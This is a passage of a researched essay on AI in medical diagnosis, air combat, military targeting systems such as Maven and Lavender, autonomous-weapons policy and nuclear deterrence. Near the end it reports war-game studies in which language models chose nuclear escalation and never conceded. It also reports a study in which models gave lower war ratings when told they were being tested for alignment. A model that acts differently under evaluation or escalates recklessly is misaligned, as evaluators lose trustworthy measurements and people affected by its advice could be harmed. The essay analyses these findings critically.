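For a long time, American doctors could defend themselves by showing that they had followed customary medical practice, but by 2009 almost half the states had replaced this rule with a general standard of reasonable care. New technology can quickly become part of the standard. Automated defibrillators, which restart the heart with an electric shock, became standard equipment for first responders in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. Froomkin and colleagues expect diagnostic AI to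 spread more easily than most devices because a hospital can send its images to a remote computer without buying expensive machinery.

The law could also discourage doctors from disagreeing with the system. A doctor who wrongly overrules it must explain to a court why she rejected the advice of a more accurate system, while one who follows it can point to its record. Allan Tucker of Brunel University told the Science Media Centre that doctors might see agreeing with the system as less risky.

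Froomkin and colleagues predict that hospitals will need fewer specialists. They expect radiologists' salaries to fall at first, and demand for radiologists could eventually shrink to almost nothing as students choose other fields. But developers often train diagnostic systems on specialists' judgements, and would need new judgements whenever better scanners produced a different kind of image. With few specialists left, developers would struggle to get these judgements or notice when a system had started to go wrong.

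The danger is greater if AI also chooses the treatment. Froomkin and colleagues cite a program that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and rated those with asthma as low risk. The asthma patients had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If hospitals had followed the program and sent such patients home, deaths might have exposed the error. A less dramatic mistake could last much longer, because if every hospital gives the same treatment, doctors can't compare the results with those of patients treated differently.

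### Whether each step follows

Past cases reasonably support the prediction that the law will require the use of superior AI, but legal pressure does not always favour the better method. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths and certain disabilities. Later studies undermined this claim, yet courts kept finding against doctors who had not used the monitors properly, and most American births still involve them.

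It may also be difficult to establish that a system is "demonstrably better". In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of patients without AI and 25.3% with it, so AI seemed to improve detection only when compared with unaided colonoscopies from the same months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of AI's apparent benefit in randomised trials could come from a similar decline in the comparison group. If so, a court could require doctors to use a system partly because using it had made them worse at working without it.

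Not all lawyers accept that an AI's better average accuracy creates a duty to use it. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors should have to use or rely on AI only if institutions have endorsed it and doctors know enough about it to make an informed judgement in each case. Courts have hardly addressed the question, and there seems to be no reported judgment that a doctor was negligent simply for working without AI or for overruling it. A patient could also sue because a doctor relied on AI, arguing that a human would have caught its mistake, and the hospital might be unable to explain how the system reached its answer.

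The disappearance of specialists is more doubtful. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that the law should require both a doctor and a machine if together they outperform the machine alone, so the pressure to drop the doctor begins only when she no longer improves the result. Some trials already suggest that doctors do not improve on a language model's results, but those trials used only written cases. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Nearly a decade later, Britain and the United States still had too few radiologists. The shortage suggests that a better score on one task does little to reduce demand for the profession, but it does not refute the prediction of Froomkin and colleagues, because no system had yet proved better at a radiologist's whole job.

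A commentary published by Equitable Growth objects to the claim about data because doctors decide afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct. This works well for false alarms, because a surgeon who operates and finds no tumour has discovered the error. A missed cancer may take years to appear, and by then nobody may connect it with the original scan. Hospitals could solve much of this problem by linking scans to patients' later health records, which would also provide training data that doesn't depend on a specialist's opinion. Databases with these links were uncommon in 2019.

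Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor. They admit that paying for both the machine and the specialist would be expensive for hospitals, and that a doctor might overrule the machine's correct diagnoses. Medical bodies have so far preferred guidance and training. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling in 2019 and has since published a curriculum for using AI safely.

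### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill often does little harm. Few people can still find a square root by hand, and an accountant who uses software to add up columns has more time for decisions that need judgement. Keeping every old skill would waste effort, and patients are better off if a medical system prevents more deaths than the skill it replaced.

This argument holds if the machine is reliable, something else can replace it when it fails, and people can check its results another way. A pocket calculator meets all three conditions because it almost never errs, a new one costs little, and anyone can catch a mistyped number with a rough estimate. An autopilot is very reliable, but when it disconnects over an ocean, only the pilots can replace it. A colonoscopy system falls between the two. If it breaks down, most patients can safely wait a few days, but if it gradually starts to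 miss more growths, the hospital needs doctors who can spot them unaided.

Where a skill matters, people can practise it. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. As machines improve, operators use the skill less often, so training costs more per use. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least experience from ordinary work.

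Aviation has adopted this remedy. After Flight 447 crashed, the BEA called for mandatory training in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

Practice alone may not preserve doctors' skills. The Polish doctors worked without AI on about half of their cases, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the decline, the useful remedy would be to measure each doctor's unaided results regularly and step in when they drop. Organisations would also have to make sure that practice sessions take place without AI. In an early pilot of the programming study, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after the researchers gave stricter instructions.

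## Air combat and military targeting

The evidence that machines outperform people is much better for air combat than for targeting, because the results of air combat are easier to check. In a dogfight, a close-range battle between aircraft, the result shows who flew better. When software recommends a building to bomb, an officer can measure how quickly the recommendation arrived but may never find out who was inside.

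### Simulated dogfights

In August 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the final of a contest between programs that fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The contest was meant to find out whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). A program from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat seven other programs and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 (DARPA, 2020, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*). The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0 (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*).

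A program evenly matched with the pilot would have only about a 3% chance of winning five fights in a row (1/2⁵), so Heron's program was probably better than this pilot in this simulator. The result is weaker evidence of how much better it was, since a program that won only 55% of its fights would still have a 5% chance of five straight wins.

The simulator also gave the AI programs an advantage. Pope and colleagues explain that it gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without the noise of real sensors, and accepted new commands 50 times a second. The human pilot had to find his opponent through a virtual reality headset. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which also entered the contest, points out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

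There was no real gun either. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a rate per second of

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

where *d* is the distance in feet, from 500 to 3,000. The rate is 1 at 500 feet and half that at 1,750 feet. The cone is 2° wide, which makes it only about 105 feet across at its far end. Keeping a moving aircraft inside it takes small, rapid corrections, and a program that can make 50 a second has an obvious advantage. Real shells need roughly a second to cover 3,000 feet, so a real pilot has to aim at the place where the target will be. In the simulator, hits counted at once, which is why Fortune (2020) compared the weapon to a laser beam.

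Justin Mock, who commentated on the final, credited Heron's program with "superhuman aiming ability" but said that it had worked in one specific scenario, according to Breaking Defense (2020). GTRI adds that the program won by attacking head-on. Pilots rarely do this because the shot is difficult and the two aircraft may collide, though a collision in a simulator does no real damage.

### Flights in real aircraft

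DARPA then moved the programs into the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it with safety pilots on board. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes how researchers try out new behaviour in a digital environment before checking it in the air. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to take control.

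DARPA did not say who won, so the flights are hardly any evidence that the software flew better than the pilot, though they are good evidence that it could follow the safety rules of a dogfight. On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the cockpit for another test flight, which Johns Hopkins APL helped to prepare. The Associated Press reported at the time that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, but it gave no scores.

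In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let a program from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter, again with a safety pilot. On its third flight, the program faced another Gripen beyond visual range, where pilots rely on radar and long-range missiles. This is closer to modern air combat than a gunfight is. Saab does not seem to have published a win rate either, so the clearest wins over human pilots are still those in the simulator.

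In all these tests, the organisers settled in advance which aircraft was the enemy. In war somebody has to work that out.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and fires either automatically or with an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt.

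In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence concluded that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. As the aircraft descended towards its base, Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew on the ground had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had included little about false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course.

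A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq launched only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force estimated that, with some 60 Patriot units operating, there were millions of opportunities for radars to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

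Suppose Patriot units observed friendly aircraft 3 million times and misread one observation in a million. Even this low error rate would produce three false alarms alongside nine real attacks, so a quarter of all alarms would be false. An operator who knew only that the system was 99.9999% accurate would have no reason to expect this. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

### From sensor data to a strike

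Patriot crews react to something that seems to be coming towards them, but in most targeting, staff look for things to attack. They increasingly use decision-support systems, software that recommends targets and leaves the formal decision to a person.

The main American one is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on the project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The data company Palantir built the later system, which covers far more of the process. Drawing on Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) and on Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the steps are roughly these:

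1. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals supply data. Maven combines more than 150 different inputs.
2. Software detects objects in the images and labels them, for example as a tank or a launcher.
3. The system brings these together with existing intelligence records and ranks the possible targets.
4. It recommends a weapon for each one and prepares a strike package.
5. Analysts check the intelligence. Lawyers consider whether the target is a lawful one and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
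6. A commander approves the strike and a crew launches the weapon.
7. Analysts study new images to assess the damage.

Military Times reports that Maven also uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. A draft saves a lawyer time, but if it is based on the same records as the target recommendation, it repeats any mistake in them.

The last step can show that a missile hit the right building, but usually not who was inside. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of about 100 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the US-led coalition acknowledged. Their sample covered only a few areas, but a gap that large suggests that armed forces often don't know how accurate their own strikes are.

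The second step is easier to test, because somebody can check whether an object in a picture really is a tank. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy. Bloomberg reported the same figure in 2024, compared with 84% for soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and added that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since then, but no newer comparison seems to be public. On this evidence, Maven was faster than people but less accurate.

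Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the same corps, that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

### The Israeli systems in Gaza

Most of the public information about Israel's targeting systems comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets. Another, Lavender, gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, according to Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), which relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. A third, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home.

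The officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

Intelligence staff estimated the 10% error rate by checking a few hundred names by hand before the army began to rely on the system. They compared the software's answers with other intelligence, so the check would have missed any case where both were wrong. The sample also came from the start of the war. People change phones and addresses during a war, so the error rate may have risen later.

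The Israeli military denies much of this account. It says that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. This is hard to reconcile with the officers' accounts, and no outside body has had access to the records that could settle the matter. The military has been more open about how quickly it produces targets. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in 2023 that it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine now produced 100 in a day.

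### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 168, and at least 123 were children.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Unnamed officials who took part in it gave the Los Angeles Times this account. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the compound by 2017 and that it had a painted playground a year later. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting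 database. The old record went into Maven with many others, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.

Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, although the officials could not say why. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams looked at the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and the one at Central Command, which ran the operation, had gone from ten people to one.

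Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, according to Military Times. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that none of the reporting shows an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

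These statements may all be true, but they don't show whether the software made the mistake more likely. American forces made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases still listed its old address. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, testified that it was the only target his agency nominated in that campaign, so a mistake like this can happen without a long list of recommendations. But a longer list gives outdated records more chances to cause one. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date, a force that attacks 1,000 targets a day can expect to act on one such record every day.

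The only published official finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September that the United States had failed "to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this went beyond negligence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports the same finding for a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

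### How tempo affects review

The effect of speed on review is simple arithmetic. If *R* reviewers each work *h* hours a day on *N* recommendations, the time for each one is

$$\text{minutes per recommendation} = \frac{60\,R\,h}{N}$$

For example, 20 reviewers working 10 hours a day would have 12,000 minutes between them. They could spend two hours on each of 100 recommendations, or 12 minutes on each of 1,000. At the 20 seconds per recommendation that Abraham's source described, they could approve 36,000 in a day, nearly the whole Lavender list.

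The table adds two assumptions that don't come from any real system: that 5% of recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time.

| Recommendations a day | Review time for each | Wrong recommendations | Share caught (assumed) | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 36,000 | 20 seconds | 1,800 | 5% | 1,710 |

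From the first row to the second, the number of recommendations rises tenfold and the number of mistaken approvals thirtyfold. More reviewers would help, but spending two hours on each of 1,000 recommendations would take 200 reviewers, and one reason to buy the software is to save staff. At Minab, more time would not have been enough if the reviewers had consulted only the faulty database. They needed a second source, such as a recent satellite image or the school's own website.

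The Patriot crew had a minute because a real missile would have reached them soon afterwards. Planners were in a hurry because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. That is a serious military reason, but it applies much less to a fixed building, such as the school in Minab, than to a missile launcher, which can be moved. Commanders could sort targets by urgency and keep the fastest procedure for those that really are urgent.

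### Whether the systems are accurate enough

Some critics think that calling such systems superhuman adds to the risk. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that debate about dangerous AI has focused on hypothetical weapons of mass destruction, while armed forces already use unreliable models for surveillance and targeting. On this view, the danger comes from inaccurate systems that their sellers and users present as better than people. People can mistake speed for quality because speed is easy to measure and sounds impressive.

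The figures support much of this objection. Nearly all the numbers that officials have volunteered are about speed. The error rates come from a leak in Israel's case and from an old test in Maven's, and soldiers did better on that test. But the comparison with people still matters, because a system that outperforms them only in speed can leave them too little time to catch its mistakes, and this problem is worse if the system is also less accurate.

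Supporters reply that faster and more precise systems could spare civilians. People misidentify targets too, especially when they are tired or frightened. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, proposed several protective uses of AI in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). Software could warn that people had entered the area of a planned strike, recognise protected symbols such as a red cross, or detect that a site had changed since staff last assessed it.

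The last of these might have saved the school in Minab. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. This is one anonymous claim about a company's own product, but it suggests that armed forces could spend some of the time AI saves them on checking targets, if they choose to.

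Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Suppose better software reduces the share of wrong recommendations in the table from 5% to 1%. At 1,000 recommendations a day, reviewers who catch 40% of errors would approve six wrong ones, compared with one in 100 under the slow process. The error rate per strike would be lower, but there would be six times as many mistakes. Civilians may well be better off if the extra strikes replace the shelling of a whole district, but probably not if the commander would otherwise have left those targets alone.

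Armed forces could gather better evidence on whether using AI changes how often strikes hit the wrong people. They could draw a random sample of past strikes, some planned with AI and some without, and let independent investigators establish who was hit. They would need about 1,100 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 4% from one of 2%. They could also run a cheaper test by planting out-of-date records in an exercise and counting how many reach the approval stage when targets are processed at different speeds.

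The Pentagon is not well prepared to collect such evidence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the department's AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had only three.

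### Rules on autonomous weapons in late 2026

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. The Pentagon summarises it as requiring that weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It also covers weapon systems, so it may largely not apply to software that only recommends targets.

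In June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). That deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published an update. One difficulty, Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is that nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

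Other changes point towards less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, but it foresees systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

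The department has also pressured its suppliers. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with unprecedented coercive measures against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, though it probably won't exist for another year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that preparations were under way, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

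International rules are no further along. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, ended a conference in Geneva by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single country can block them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weak wording to opposition from arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

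In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and it pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before. Even a treaty this strict might not cover Maven or Lavender, because in both cases a person formally approves the strike.

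## Nuclear deterrence and crisis decisions

Finding the enemy's weapons helps an armed force in a conventional war, but nuclear deterrence depends partly on nobody being able to find them all. A country has second-strike capability if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, and an enemy who knows this has little reason to attack first. Nuclear powers protect this capability by putting missiles on submarines, or on trucks that keep moving. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), points out that three NATO countries and Russia treat the difficulty of detecting missile submarines as central to deterrence.

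People struggle to track such weapons because the search areas are huge and the signals are faint. An AI system that tracked them much better could weaken deterrence even if it could do nothing else.

### The arithmetic of hidden submarines

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker finds each one independently with probability *p*. The attacker finds all ten with probability *p*¹⁰, so the chance that at least one escapes is

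$$P = 1 - p^{10}$$

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance that at least one escapes | Average number that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 90% | 65% | 1 |
| 95% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 10% | 0.1 |

A navy that could find half of an enemy's submarines would be doing very well, but a surprise attack would still almost certainly fail to disarm the enemy. Even with a 95% chance of finding each submarine, the attacker would have a 40% chance of missing at least one, which could carry dozens of warheads.

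The formula holds only if finding one submarine doesn't make the attacker more likely to find the others. That assumption is reasonable if each discovery depends on local luck, such as a noisy pump or a passing patrol, but not if a new detection method works against the whole fleet. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker has a method that reveals all ten submarines, and that otherwise each submarine has an independent 50% chance of being found. Each submarine's overall chance of being found is then 55%. If the discoveries were independent, the attacker would find all ten only 0.25% of the time (0.55¹⁰), but with the possibility of a shared method the figure is about 10%, and building ten more submarines would hardly reduce it.

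Pruet and colleagues describe one possible route to a breakthrough in undersea sensing. Researchers already use AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance of a steel hull from background noise. Some extremely sensitive magnetic detectors use superconductors. AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make these detectors easier to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed such a discovery. Pruet and colleagues also imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that the following decade brings as much progress as a century would have at the old rate. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and they acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

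### Why a believed advantage can be dangerous

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) calls a situation stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first. A country that thinks its enemy can find its weapons may feel that pressure, and its precautions can make war more likely. It may scatter its submarines and launchers during a crisis, which can look like preparation for an attack. It may let local commanders fire if the leadership is dead, as the Soviet Union's Perimeter system would reportedly have done, but then more people could start a nuclear war. It may also plan to fire as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles, so a false alarm could start one.

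These reactions depend on what leaders believe about *p*, which they can't observe. Suppose the true figure is 50%, but the weaker side fears it is 95%. The weaker side would think it had a 60% chance of losing all ten submarines in a surprise attack, when the real chance was about 0.1%. The stronger side could also overestimate its own software and attack as a result. Software improvements are also harder to observe than new missiles or ships. Pruet and colleagues note that an adversary may be unable to see an advance made inside a data centre.

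### Whether an attacker could hit everything at once

Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that AI will soon expose these weapons. Underwater drones have little room for batteries, must stay quiet to avoid detection, and have difficulty communicating through seawater. Watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics, not just AI, would need to improve.

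On land, an attacker that finds a mobile launcher must also pass on its position and get a weapon there before it moves. If the launcher travels at 50 kilometres an hour and the weapon takes 20 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within about 17 kilometres of where it was found, an area of some 870 square kilometres. The attacker would have to track the launcher continuously and correct the weapon's course in flight, while the defender tried to hide the launcher or jam the signals.

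The attacker would also have to destroy nearly all the targets at about the same time, since any survivors could fire back. In the submarine example, if the attacker finds each submarine with 95% probability but destroys only 90% of those it finds, the chance that at least one survives rises from 40% to 79%.

These are strong reasons to think that a disarming attack would be reckless today. They are weaker for later decades, because AI might help to solve the engineering problems with batteries and electronics. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expect. A frightened government might also doubt that its enemy would find the technical objections convincing.

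### Escalation at machine speed

AI could also put pressure on nuclear decisions by speeding up conventional war. Horowitz explains that leaders may fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, which gives them a reason to delegate authority or prepare to launch on warning. Automated systems on opposing sides could also react to each other, as trading programs did in the 2010 market crash. An exchange paused trading for five seconds during that crash, but no institution could pause a war in the same way.

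In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction instead, and this is now the usual example of human judgement preventing disaster. The system didn't use machine learning. A modern version that did would have to learn largely from simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones. If it worked well for years, the military might remove the watch officer, or the officer might stop questioning it.

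Faster detection could also make a crisis safer. If software confirmed a launch in one minute instead of five, a leader would gain four minutes to look for signs of a false alarm.

Horowitz argues that the outcome depends on time, uncertainty and each state's confidence in its second strike. People often overestimate a new technology at first, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and eventually learn what it can do. He thinks AI is most dangerous during the early period of overconfidence. Uncertainty about technical progress matters because the worst case is a system impressive enough that people deploy it while it is still unreliable.

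States that are sure they could retaliate have little reason to take risks with AI. Horowitz suggests automation may be more tempting to states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan. Russia, which relies heavily on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber.

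Michael Horowitz, a senior Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, points out that awareness of the risks could also make states more cautious. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control of escalation, so they have good reasons not to hand nuclear decisions to software they can't fully test. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to settle the question. His argument also implies that the states that feel most vulnerable will be the least cautious, and a single incautious state could start a nuclear war.

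### War games with language models

Military staff could also use language models for analysis and advice, so researchers have tested how models behave in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

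In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels of escalation.

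| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for the enemy's homeland. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed to this gap. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, though it had already chosen extreme actions. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing.

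Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that the models' leaders expected to win. In the version where the model's side would win even without a nuclear launch, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Sonnet never launched in this version when the instructions were in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

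*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios written by experts, with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers but threatened it in 8% to 22%. When asked the same question five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though the countries' real nuclear policies may justify some of that difference.

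GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 studies, and its rate of nuclear use ranged from under 2% to 100%. The length of the games explains part of the gap. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would have a 28% chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. Differences in the rules and instructions probably explain most of the rest.

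Models may also behave differently when told that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a conventional or unspecified "full-scale war" from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence telling the models that he was testing their alignment with human values. All 20 models gave lower ratings.

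These experiments show that a model's advice can change with details that should not affect it, such as the language of the question, so governments have good reason not to rely on a single answer. The experiments can't show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, or whether a leader would follow the recommendation. A multiple-choice test also does not measure how a real adviser influences decisions by summarising intelligence and choosing which options to present.

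They also provide little evidence about whether models give better or worse advice than people. Jensen and colleagues had no human comparison group, and their questions had no correct answers. They cite an earlier US–China war game by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but more aggressive advice is not necessarily worse.

### Pledges of human control

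Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel.

The best-known pledge dates from 16 November 2024, when US President Joe Biden met China's President Xi Jinping in Lima. The White House said the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as reported in BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

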